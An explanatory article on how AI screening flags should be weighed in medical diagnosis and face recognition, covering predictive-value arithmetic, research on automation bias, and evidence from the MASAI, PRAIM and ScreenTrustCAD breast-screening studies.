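# AI flags in diagnosis and identity checking: prompts for review or final decisions

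## What a flag says and what a review adds

Screening software sorts through many people, images or records to pick out the few that need attention. Hospitals use it on mammograms and retinal photographs, and police forces use it on faces from security cameras. A flag is its output for one person, such as a mark on a scan or a name on a list of likely matches. A verdict is a conclusion that someone acts on without further inquiry, such as a diagnosis, an arrest or a refusal. An institution that receives a flag can treat it as a reason to investigate or as a verdict.

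An independent review separates a flag from a final decision. The reviewer uses evidence or judgement that does not come from the flag, and can overturn the flag. Someone who only opens the file, sees the flag and clicks "confirm" has not done an independent review, whatever their job title.

Most screening software computes a score for each person and flags anyone whose score passes a threshold. No threshold separates the sick from the healthy perfectly, because the scores of the two groups overlap. *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide for policy-makers from the World Health Organization's European office, explains that lowering the threshold raises the test's sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) but reduces its specificity (the share of non-cases it correctly clears).

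The person who holds a flag needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct. Sensitivity and specificity alone don't determine it, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of those screened who have the condition.

Medicine has long kept screening apart from diagnosis for this reason. "A screening test is not intended to be diagnostic," Wilson and Jungner wrote in 1968, in the principles that WHO still reprints. The British health service's *NHS screening explained* compares screening to a sieve in which most people pass through, and the clinic offers the few who remain a further investigation, which is the confirming test. Programmes often make the first test very sensitive, accept the many false positives that result, and rely on a second test with high specificity to remove them. Even a flag that leads only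 to an investigation can harm someone. WHO lists bowel perforation after colonoscopy and miscarriage after amniocentesis among the complications, along with anxiety that for some people lasts three years or more.

### One hundred thousand people

Suppose that 100,000 people attend screening for a disease and 600 of them have it. The software has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 540 of the 600 true cases and misses 60. Its specificity is 95%, so it also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,400 healthy people, which is 4,970. Of the 5,510 people flagged, 540 (9.8%) have the disease.

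Healthy people outnumber sick ones by about 166 to 1, so even when the software works properly, a small error rate among the healthy produces far more flags than a high success rate among the sick. A more sensitive setting does not help with this problem. If the clinic lowers the threshold until sensitivity reaches 95% and specificity drops to 90%, the software catches 570 cases but also flags 9,940 healthy people, so only 5.4% of its flags are right.

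A reviewer examines each person flagged by the original software, using fresh evidence and with the same 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity as the software. She confirms 486 of the 540 flagged people who have the disease and about 249 of the 4,970 who don't, so 66% of the people she confirms have it. Another reviewer with the same skill accepts half of the flags without looking and properly examines the other half. He confirms 513 people who have the disease and about 2,609 who don't, so about 16% of the people he confirms have it.

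| What the reviewer does | True cases confirmed | Healthy people confirmed | Share of confirmations that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every flag | 540 | 4,970 | 9.8% |
| Accepts half unexamined, checks the rest | 513 | 2,609 | 16% |
| Checks every flag independently | 486 | 249 | 66% |

In the middle row, the reviewer checks half the flags and accepts the rest unchecked. He reaches only 16%, well below the roughly 38% that half the benefit of a full review would give, because nine out of ten of the flags he accepts unchecked are wrong, and those errors outweigh the gains from checking the other half.

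Independent review also causes some cases to be missed, as the first column of figures in the table shows. The careful reviewer wrongly clears 54 people who have the disease, so she and the software together catch 486 of 600 cases, or 81%, while the software alone caught 90%. In this example she also spares about 4,700 healthy people a wrong diagnosis. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does and how much a false confirmation does.

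The software also misses 60 cases, and a reviewer who sees only flagged scans cannot find them, however careful she is. If she also read the nearly 95,000 unflagged scans, she would find 54 of the 60 but wrongly mark about 4,720 of the 94,430 healthy people in that group. Only about 1% of the people she marked there would have the condition. A clinic that reviews only flagged scans, usually because of cost, therefore treats the absence of a flag as a final decision.

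### The same result in odds

The arithmetic is easier to remember as odds. Before any test, the odds that a person has the disease are 600 to 99,400, or about 1 to 166. A positive result multiplies those odds by the test's likelihood ratio, which is how often the result occurs in sick people divided by how often it occurs in healthy ones. For the software, this is 0.90 divided by 0.05, or 18. The odds after a flag are therefore 18 to 166, or roughly 1 to 9, which matches the earlier 9.8%. The careful reviewer has the same likelihood ratio, so her confirmation multiplies the odds by another 18, bringing them to nearly 2 to 1, or 66%.

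The half-attentive reviewer confirms 95% of flagged sick people and 52.5% of flagged healthy ones, so his confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 divided by 0.525, or about 1.8. Confirmation from a reviewer who accepts every flag has a likelihood ratio of 1, which leaves the odds that the patient is sick unchanged.

The second multiplication rests on a condition that is easy to miss. Written out in full, with F for a flag and R for the reviewer's confirmation, the calculation is:

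odds after both = prior odds × [P(F given sick) ÷ P(F given healthy)] × [P(R given F and sick) ÷ P(R given F and healthy)]

The last bracket describes how the reviewer performs on people the software has already flagged. The example used her general accuracy, 0.90 over 0.05, which is correct only if her errors and the software's are independent given the person's true state. Among healthy people, she must be no more likely to err on those the software wrongly flagged than on the others, and among sick people, no more likely to catch those the software caught than those it missed. Her findings and the flags will still agree more often than chance, since both respond to the disease.

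The condition fails if the reviewer relies on the flag, as the half-attentive reviewer does, but it can also fail if she never sees the flag. Suppose some healthy people have a harmless shadow on their scans that looks like disease to both the software and doctors. A reviewer who reads the scans without seeing the flags still has an overall specificity of 95%, but she tends to make errors on the same people as the software. She wrongly confirms 40% of the healthy people it flagged and only about 3% of the other healthy people. Her likelihood ratio on flagged people therefore drops from 18 to 2.25, and her confirmations are right about 20% of the time instead of 66%.

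Hiding the flag from a reviewer is not always enough, because a reviewer who looks at the same picture can still make the same mistake. Evidence of another kind, such as a tissue sample for a shadow on a scan or an alibi for a face match, tends to go wrong for different reasons, so it is more useful than a second reading of the same picture with the same nominal accuracy.

The odds also explain why one test can serve for screening in one place and for diagnosis in another. Oregon State University's *Screening and Diagnostic Testing*, an open textbook chapter, notes that the two often use the same tests in different contexts. AFMC's *Screening*, from a Canadian primer on public health, says they differ in prior risk, because a person being screened has no symptoms and an apparently average risk, while a person who comes for diagnosis has signs that raise it. If one in five patients at a specialist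 clinic had the invented disease, the prior odds would be 1 to 4, and the same flag from the same software would be right 82% of the time.

Smaller differences in prevalence also matter. WHO's map of estimated breast cancer prevalence among women aged 50 to 69 ranges from under 683 per 100,000 in some countries to 1,302 or more in others. The hypothetical software's flags would be right 11% of the time at a prevalence of 683 per 100,000 and 19% of the time at 1,302. To judge how far to trust a flag, a hospital therefore needs to know how common the disease is among the people it will test, as well as the vendor's accuracy figures.

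Face recognition comes in two forms, with very different prior odds that a match is correct. One-to-one verification compares a live face with a single stored image, as a passport gate does. Nearly everyone who presents a passport is its holder, so the odds favour a true match before the comparison is made. A one-to-many search compares one face with a whole database and returns a ranked list of similar faces. The person sought may not be in the database, and every added record is another chance of a false match.

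### Automation bias

Researchers call the half-attentive reviewer's problem automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output, or the lack of one, instead of searching for and weighing evidence oneself. Psychologists first studied it in cockpits, before the present generation of AI. In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied, although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

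In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer displays replace most of the dials. They defined the bias as errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A commission error is acting on a wrong flag, and an omission error is missing something because the software did not flag it. The 60 unflagged patients in the example are the software's own misses. They become omission errors when somebody who has the scan at hand does not look at it properly because it has no mark.

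*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an experiment that measured both kinds. Eighty students flew a simple simulator. They kept a joystick on a moving target, watched gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so the right response was to trust the instruments whenever the aid disagreed with them.

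Students who had the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events that it missed, while students without it overlooked 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They made these errors even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, which they put at about 82% on average when it was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

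The same students handled 88.67 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.68 for those without the aid. The aid improved overall performance but also led people to make errors that almost nobody makes without it. People can argue for a long time about whether a tool "helps" or "causes bias" if they don't notice that it can do both.

In a follow-up, Skitka tested several remedies. Adding a second crew member made no measurable difference, nor did displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction or requiring participants to verify. Only training about the two kinds of error helped, cutting commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but leaving omission errors unchanged.

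Results from students doing joystick tasks for course credit may not fully carry over to radiologists reading patients' scans, but expertise does not seem to prevent complacency about automation. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the field, found complacency in novices and experts alike, and found that simple practice did not overcome it. The review tied complacency to the strain of doing several tasks at once. Later evidence, cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, extends automation bias to single tasks such as looking for cancer on an image. Measured rates of automation bias among doctors who work with current AI tools vary a good deal.

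### Not looking, and looking but deferring

A reviewer may follow a wrong flag because she never consulted the evidence against it, or she may know that evidence and follow the flag anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias. They regard weak bias as a form of negligence and strong bias as misplaced deference, in which the operator gives the system's output more authority than it warrants. Telling a reviewer to look at the scan again may correct weak bias, but it does little for strong bias because the reviewer has already looked.

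Skitka had tried to find out whether commission errors in the simulator came from discounting evidence from sources other than the computer or from failing to check it. Seventy students read about an aircraft in which the computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated trouble in the other. They then made 18 choices, each with the reliability of the computer and of the gauges stated as percentages. If people discounted the other evidence, they should have favoured the computer, but the average was 0.01 on a scale from −1 (always the gauges) to +1 (always the computer), and most people chose whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that the errors came from a failure to check.

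Two further scenarios, one about a car and one about a nuclear plant, complicated this a little. When either the computer or the gauges indicated a need for action and the other did not, people tended to favour action, whichever source had indicated it. This tendency was strongest where doing nothing might be disastrous, as when a wrong decision not to shut down the nuclear plant could release radioactivity. Similarly, a flag for cancer or for a wanted man prompts action, while the evidence against it is only a reason to leave the person alone. Some of what looks like faith in machines may be a preference for acting when the alternative is frightening.

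More recent work provides better evidence of strong bias. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024. Players first judged from a partner's record whether that partner would cooperate, and some then received advice to cooperate. Among players who had judged the partner very likely to defect, 6% cooperated without advice, while 44% set aside their own judgment and cooperated when the advice was labeled as coming from an AI. The same advice had no significant effect when it was labeled as coming from an expert.

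The two results are less opposed than they look, because Skitka's students saw both error rates at every choice, while the players in the trust game saw only a label. A reviewer who does not know how often the software errs on people like the one before her is more like the players than the students. Failure to check and overtrust may well operate together. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort, which fits a failure to check, and also when they viewed AI favourably, which fits overtrust.

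### When following the tool is justified

Following a flag can still be reasonable. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at something they cannot verify, or could not verify in a reasonable time. They also hold that an operator can be charged with bias only if someone trained for the role could, with effort, have recognised the contrary evidence. A reviewer with an impossible workload could not have done this, so the fault lies with whoever set the workload, although the effect on the patient or suspect is the same.

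Some people follow a tool to protect themselves rather than because they overestimate it. In a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many did not think risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it anyway because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Their institutions' incentives cause this reliance, so education about automation bias will not remove it.

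Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when reliance matches what the system can actually do, regardless of how confident the reviewer is. This is their reply to a harder objection, that strong bias may simply be good sense when a reviewer lacks confidence in her own reading and has seen the software do well. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy, but he is not sure. He knows that the scoring software learned from data with too few such applicants, yet he defers to its high-risk label. His good experience with the software in general does not justify this, because he had a specific reason to doubt it in this case.

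That seems right, but the reply relies too much on outcomes. Someone who sensibly follows a good tool will sometimes be wrong, so one bad result doesn't show that she is biased. The odds are a better test. In the invented disease example, suppose an equally accurate reviewer finds nothing in a flagged patient. Her negative finding should cut the chance of disease from 9.8% to about 1%, so if she still upholds the flag as a diagnosis, she is ignoring good evidence. Suppose instead that the reviewer is much weaker, catching 60% of cases and clearing 60% of healthy people. His negative finding lowers the chance only from 9.8% to 6.8%, and if he could veto flags, he would discard 216 of the 540 true cases that the software found. He would do better to send the patient for a proper confirming test, whatever he thinks he sees. The opposite of over-reliance, refusing advice that is better than one's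 own judgement, is studied separately as algorithm aversion.

Whether a flag justifies action also depends on what the action is. A flag that indicates a 9.8% chance of a serious disease is ample reason for another scan, but not for surgery.

It is difficult to tell from a single real decision whether a reviewer showed automation bias or relied on the software for good reason. The European Union's AI Act names automation bias, and no other cognitive bias, as something that people who oversee high-risk systems should be able to stay aware of. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that this bias is hard to prove because for many decisions nobody can establish what the correct, unbiased outcome would have been. An experiment can avoid this problem by using cases with known answers and comparing reviewers who see the software's output with reviewers who do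 not. A hospital or police force looking back at one file usually has neither a known answer nor a comparison group.

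## Breast screening in Sweden and Germany: where the AI's flag enters the reading

Breast screening comes closer than most fields to having both confirmed outcomes and a comparison group. Biopsies show which women with suspicious scans have cancer, and registries record tumours diagnosed later. The comparison group comes from a randomised trial of AI-supported reading in Sweden with more than 100,000 women.

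European programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram (double reading). If neither finds anything suspicious, the woman hears that her scan is clear and returns for the next round, usually about two years later. If they suspect cancer, the clinic recalls her for further tests such as ultrasound or a biopsy. Radiologists settle doubtful scans at a consensus meeting. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. The second reading doubles the work for this small gain, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

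In breast screening, a clear result is the final decision, because nobody examines the woman again until the next round unless she develops symptoms. So it matters who is allowed to clear a scan, and whether that person has already seen the software's output.

### MASAI: a score before the reading

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI, recruited women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. After each mammogram, a computer randomly assigned the images to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI support.

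In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. The version used in the trial was calibrated to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This use of AI is triage, because the software's score determined how much human attention each case got.

The radiologist sees the score in her worklist and again on the image monitor, so she knows it before she has formed her own view. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marks suspicious areas in the image as a reading aid. The trial asked radiologists to look at the images without the marks first and turn them on at the end. When two radiologists read the same mammogram, the second can see what the first concluded, as is usual in that region.

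Radiologists were told to recall women with scores above 9.8, the top 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false positive. This made recall the default for these women, whereas radiologists normally need a reason to recall someone.

Radiologists could still override the default recall, and they usually did. The Hospitalist reported 490 examinations in this top group in the trial's interim results. Radiologists recalled 189 of the women, 136 of whom had cancer, and overrode the default for the other 301 examinations (61%). The flag was still a strong sign of cancer. At least 28% of the flagged women had cancer, compared with 0.6% of all women in the AI group, and their 136 cancers made up more than half of the 244 that screening had found in the whole AI group by then.

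Professional advice gives radiologists even more freedom than MASAI did. In *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025), the European Society of Breast Imaging advises that radiologists may accept or overrule an AI finding without explaining why in their report. This protects their judgement, but a hospital that follows the advice will have little evidence of why a radiologist dismissed a correct flag.

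Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, report the results for the whole trial. Screening found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group (6.4 per 1,000) and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (5.0 per 1,000). The detection rate was 29% higher with AI (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 1,110 recalls and the control group 1,027. Almost the same number of women had a false alarm, 772 with AI and 765 without.

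The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the control group's 109,692. Most of the reduction came from triage, which sent about nine in ten mammograms to one radiologist instead of two.

### What "non-inferior" means for interval cancers

A higher detection rate does not show that screening missed fewer dangerous cancers. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. These tend to be more aggressive than cancers found at screening. Some grow quickly from nothing visible, so not all of them are reading errors. But Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which 20–30% of interval cancers had shown highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

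*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tested whether AI-supported reading was worse than the old method by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. AI-supported reading would pass if the whole confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates lay below 1.20, and it passed narrowly, with an upper limit of 1.18. The margin amounts to about 0.35 extra interval cancers per 1,000 women, or about one per 2,800. Whether 44% less reading justifies that possible increase is a judgement about harm that statistics cannot settle.

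The result does not show that AI prevents interval cancers, because the confidence interval includes 1. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announces "fewer missed cancer cases" and 12% fewer interval cancers, based on 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Large tumours and aggressive subtypes were also less common among the interval cancers in the AI group, but Gommers and colleagues present those comparisons only as descriptive.

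They also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% while specificity stayed at 98.5%. The sensitivity figures need some care because undiagnosed cancers cannot be counted. Each figure is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which is 338 out of 420 with AI and 262 out of 355 without it. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors had diagnosed 65 more in the AI group by the end of follow-up.

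Chance may explain part of the difference. Otherwise, most of the extra cancers must have undiagnosed counterparts in the control group. Some of those will turn up at the next screening round, when they are larger, and the purpose of screening is to find them earlier. Others might never have caused trouble. Finding either kind raises sensitivity, but finding the second kind is overdiagnosis, which leads to treatment the woman did not need.

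Hernström and colleagues have some evidence against overdiagnosis as the explanation for the 76 extra cancers found at screening. Of these, 53 were invasive, and most of the invasive ones were small and had not spread to the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ cancers, which have not broken out of the tissue where they began, and none of that increase was in the lowest grade. This evidence is reassuring but not decisive because, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer were endpoints of the trial.

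### What MASAI cannot separate

MASAI compared two complete ways of running a screening service. The AI group differed from the control group in the score shown beforehand, the marks, the instruction about the top 1% and the number of radiologists. The results don't show which of these differences led to the detection of more cancers. Perhaps the marks pointed to tumours that radiologists would have overlooked, or a score of 10 made them look harder. A hospital that adopts the triage without the instruction, or the marks without the triage, is using a system that MASAI did not test.

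The trial also cannot show how often automation bias occurred. If a mammogram with a visible tumour gets a score of 3, a single radiologist might see the low score, read quickly and clear the scan, and no colleague would check her reading. Her omission error would be counted among the 82 interval cancers, along with tumours that were invisible at the time and tumours she would have missed without the software. The AI group as a whole did not end up much worse off, but a good total can hide new errors, as it did in Skitka's simulator. To measure these errors, researchers have to give radiologists wrong suggestions deliberately, which they can do only with test images.

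The radiologists and equipment also limit how widely the results apply. The sixteen radiologists all worked at one reading unit, and most had more than five years' experience. Only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. All the images came from one manufacturer's machines.

### PRAIM: a tag before the reading and an alert after it

The German study PRAIM covered a wider range of clinics, with 12 screening sites, 119 radiologists and five makes of mammography machine. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed data from 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who attended between July 2021 and February 2023. The software was Vara MG, made by the Berlin company Vara, which employed some of the paper's authors.

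Two radiologists still read every mammogram independently. For each examination, each radiologist could choose Vara's viewer or the clinic's ordinary one. Vara's viewer showed a "normal" tag on the examinations that the software rated least suspicious, which were well over half of the total, but the radiologist still had to read them.

The software also rated about 1.5% of examinations highly suspicious, but it did not show the radiologist this rating at first. An alert appeared only if she cleared the scan. It outlined the suspicious area, and she had to either change her assessment or reject the alert. Vara calls this the safety net. Unlike MASAI's score, it appears after the radiologist has assessed the scan herself. If either radiologist's final assessment was suspicious, a consensus meeting decided whether to recall the woman.

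In the AI group of 260,739 women, the software rated 3,959 examinations suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert for the 2,233 examinations they had cleared, and accepted it for 1,077 (48%) of them. Consensus meetings then recalled 541 of the women, and 204 had cancer. About one in 11 of the alerts radiologists saw led to a cancer diagnosis, and these cancers were 12% of all those found by screening in the AI group.

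Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have gone undetected. That is probably right for many of them, but two readers examined each woman's scan, and the other reader may already have marked some of the same scans.

Less is known about the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected. Some of the women flagged may have had cancer, and only two or three years of follow-up will show how many. The 48% acceptance rate shows that radiologists did not simply obey the software, but it does not show whether they rejected the right alerts.

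The "normal" tag works in the opposite direction. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may "exploit automation bias" by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women. That benefits healthy women, as they intend, but the same bias could also make a radiologist less likely to recall a woman with cancer whose examination is tagged "normal".

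Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged "normal", with 1,905 recalls. In the control group, where the software computed the same ratings but the ordinary viewer did not show them, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 "normal" examinations. The rates were 0.13 per 1,000 with the tag displayed and 0.23 without it. Automation bias would produce this pattern, but the comparison rests on 45 cancers in two groups that were not randomised. Recalls among "normal" examinations were also slightly more common in the AI group, which would be unexpected if radiologists had stopped looking.

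### Why PRAIM's headline figures need an adjustment

Before statistical adjustment, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. Recalls were also higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 compared with 38.4. After adjustment, the cancer detection rates were 6.7 and 5.7 per 1,000, an increase of 17.6% with AI (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The adjusted recall rate was slightly lower with AI, at 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

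The adjustment was necessary because radiologists had sorted the cases themselves. Their worklists already showed which examinations were tagged "normal", and some radiologists read all of those in Vara's viewer, then switched to the ordinary viewer for the rest. They switched partly because the ordinary viewer had a better zoom and partly because consensus meetings ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same software. As a result, the control group had a larger share of harder cases. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan.

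The researchers used overlap weighting. For each examination, they estimated how likely it was to end up in the AI group, based on who read it and whether the software had rated it normal. They gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way and the least to those nearly certain to end up in one group. As a check, they repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should have shown no effect. The difference was 0.8%, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so the check does not rule out a remaining bias about half the size of the reported benefit.

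The control group wasn't entirely free of AI either. A radiologist who noticed that a scan had no "normal" tag and then opened it in the ordinary viewer already knew something about the software's rating. If this made her more careful, the study understates what the AI added. PRAIM's result still has some value and points in the same direction as MASAI's, but because of these problems, PRAIM on its own supports a weaker conclusion than its size suggests.

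The extra cancers found in PRAIM also differ from those in MASAI. After adjustment, PRAIM found about one additional cancer per 1,000 women. Ductal carcinoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, accounted for about 0.6 per 1,000. Invasive cancers accounted for the other 0.4, and the confidence interval for that increase includes zero. Overdiagnosis is therefore a more serious worry in PRAIM than in MASAI.

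PRAIM did not measure how much work the AI saved, because the researchers could time only the readings in Vara's viewer. They calculated that if no one read the examinations tagged "normal", readings would fall by 56.7% and recalls by 15%, while the detection rate would still be 16.7% above the control group's. The tag would then be a final decision, and the 20 cancers that radiologists found in spite of it would go undetected until symptoms or a later round. The detection rate would still be higher because the safety net's gains are much larger than this loss. A clinic could also keep the safety net and have radiologists continue to read the scans tagged "normal", though this would take more work.

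### ScreenTrustCAD: a separate reader

In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, Dembrower and colleagues had two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The software scored the same images separately, and any case that scored above a set limit went to the consensus meeting, even if both radiologists had cleared it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes this arrangement.

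This design lets researchers compare several ways of reading the same women's mammograms, so differences between groups of patients cannot distort the result. Eisemann and colleagues report that one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women. Schiaffino and colleagues report a 44% reduction in workload. They add that the AI alone was non-inferior to double reading, and that two radiologists plus the AI found the most cancers but raised doubts about efficiency.

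The effect of a flag that only the AI has raised depends largely on how the consensus meeting responds. Lehnen and colleagues ran the same arrangement in Germany with 15,356 women at one screening unit. The radiologists sent 1,403 cases to the meeting, and the AI added another 861 that both radiologists had cleared. The meeting, which could now see the AI's output, recalled 149 of those 861 women, or 17%, and ten of them had cancer. It recalled 49% of the 1,403 cases that a radiologist had flagged, and about 15% of the women recalled from that group had cancer.

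The AI-only flags came from scans that two radiologists had already judged clear, so the more obvious cancers were gone and a smaller share of these flags led to a cancer diagnosis than of the radiologists' own. Ten of the 861 women flagged only by the AI had cancer, a rate of 1.2%, compared with 0.75% for all the women screened. The true rate could be higher, because the 712 women whom the meeting did not recall had no further tests. Finding the ten cancers meant 61% more cases for the meeting and 139 more false alarms.

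| Study and method | Women | Cancers found per 1,000 | Recalls per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 | Reading work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, AI-supported | 53,043 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 14.6 | 61,248 readings |
| MASAI, double reading | 52,872 | 5.0 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 109,692 readings |
| PRAIM, AI-supported (adjusted) | 260,739 | 6.7 | 37.4 | 30.7 | Two readers per scan |
| PRAIM, double reading (adjusted) | 201,079 | 5.7 | 38.3 | 32.6 | Two readers per scan |
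| Lehnen and colleagues, double reading plus AI | 15,356 | 7.5 | 54.6 | 47.1 | Two readers per scan, 2,264 cases at the meeting |
| Lehnen and colleagues, double reading alone | Same women | 6.8 | 44.9 | 38.0 | Two readers per scan, 1,403 cases at the meeting |

The rows can be compared fairly only within each study, because the German radiologists recalled about twice as many women as the Swedish ones even without AI, and the Swedish trial included women from the age of 40.

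The case for using the AI as a separate reader is that it makes different mistakes from radiologists. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI scored 13 of the 14 invasive lobular cancers at 10, while the average radiologist caught seven. The AI missed 13 of the 115 cancers. Four of those were triple-negative, an aggressive subtype, and at least one radiologist had caught each of them. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a low-risk type. These are small numbers from one unit, and the study did not follow women up for interval cancers, so its sensitivity figures are certainly too high. The results still suggest a trade-off in replacing one of the two radiologists with the AI. By the study's estimate, this would find the ten cancers that only the AI caught but miss four or five that the two radiologists would have caught.

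A single radiologist can also review such flags instead of a consensus meeting. Lehnen and colleagues also describe a study by Ng and colleagues in which one radiologist reviewed the cases that only the AI had flagged. With this extra review, the study found 7% more cancers than double reading alone.

### The same score after a software update

Lund University says many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening. Italy's national guidelines now suggest using AI to choose between single and double reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (Bertolaccini, La Vecchia and colleagues, 2026). But a clinic that starts today may well install a newer program than the one in the MASAI trial, which used Transpara 1.7. Version 2.1 has been available for clinical use since December 2024.

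Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran an older and a newer version of the model on the same 117,709 examinations from Norway's screening programme. The women had attended between 2009 and 2018, so the researchers already knew which of them had cancer. The newer version was better overall, and scored 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found as 10, compared with 87.1% for the older one.

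The overall improvement conceals movement in both directions:

| Cancers | Score 10 in both versions | Raised to 10 by the update | Dropped below 10 by the update | Below 10 in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at screening (737) | 631 | 58 | 11 | 37 |
| Interval cancers (200) | 66 | 23 | 24 | 87 |

Under MASAI's rule, a woman gets a second reader if her score is 10. With the update, 58 of the women whose cancers were found by screening would gain a second reader and 11 would lose one. One woman with a four-millimetre tumour went from a score of 5 to a score of 10. Among the 200 women with interval cancers, 47 moved into or out of the group scoring 10, but the totals for the two versions, 90 and 89, don't show this.

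The newer version also gave a score of 10 to more healthy women. Of the 3,071 women who had had false alarms, 963 received that score, up from 774 with the older version. No radiologist saw either version's scores when reading these mammograms, so the comparison cannot show whether more of these women would now be recalled. At the low end of the scale, the share of examinations with a score of 2 rose from 5.0% to 9.1%.

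The same score from the same software can mean different things at different clinics. Transpara 1.7 gave a score of 10 to 10.1% of the Norwegian examinations, but to only 8.0% of those in the study by Lehnen and colleagues, who used it without recalibrating it for their patients. The MASAI researchers set their cut-off for the top 1% at 9.8, based on the scores in their own screening population. A clinic that copied this cut-off without checking its own score distribution might apply the instruction to recall to many more than 1% of women, or to far fewer.

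Vara updated the AI models three times during PRAIM, so the published detection rate is an average over several models and may not describe any one of them. Allowing updates makes the study more like ordinary practice, but a clinic cannot assume that the figures apply to the version it has bought. Before switching to a new version, the clinic can at least do what Larsen and colleagues did and run old mammograms with known outcomes through it. That would show which cancers no longer receive high scores, but not how the clinic's radiologists will react to the new scores.

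## What radiologists and pathologists do when the AI is wrong

Researchers can use old scans to show radiologists any number of wrong suggestions without harming patients. The worry that software misleads radiologists is older than current AI. Several studies found that earlier computer-aided detection programs, which put marks on mammograms, could make radiologists' readings worse (Imaging Technology News, 2023).

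In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, which the researchers presented as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

Radiologists at every experience level did far worse on the 12 mammograms for which the AI suggested the wrong category. Inexperienced readers chose the correct category for 79.7% of mammograms when the suggestion was right and for 19.8% when it was wrong. Moderately experienced readers fell from 81.3% to 24.8%, and very experienced readers from 82.3% to 45.5%.

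The radiologists had an AI suggestion for every mammogram, so these figures compare their accuracy when the suggestion was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. They don't show how much less accurate a radiologist would be with AI than without it. Correct suggestions probably raised the scores on the other mammograms, so some of the 60-point gap among inexperienced readers would come from losing that help rather than from being misled. A rating also counted as wrong if it was one category off, even where that would not have changed the woman's care.

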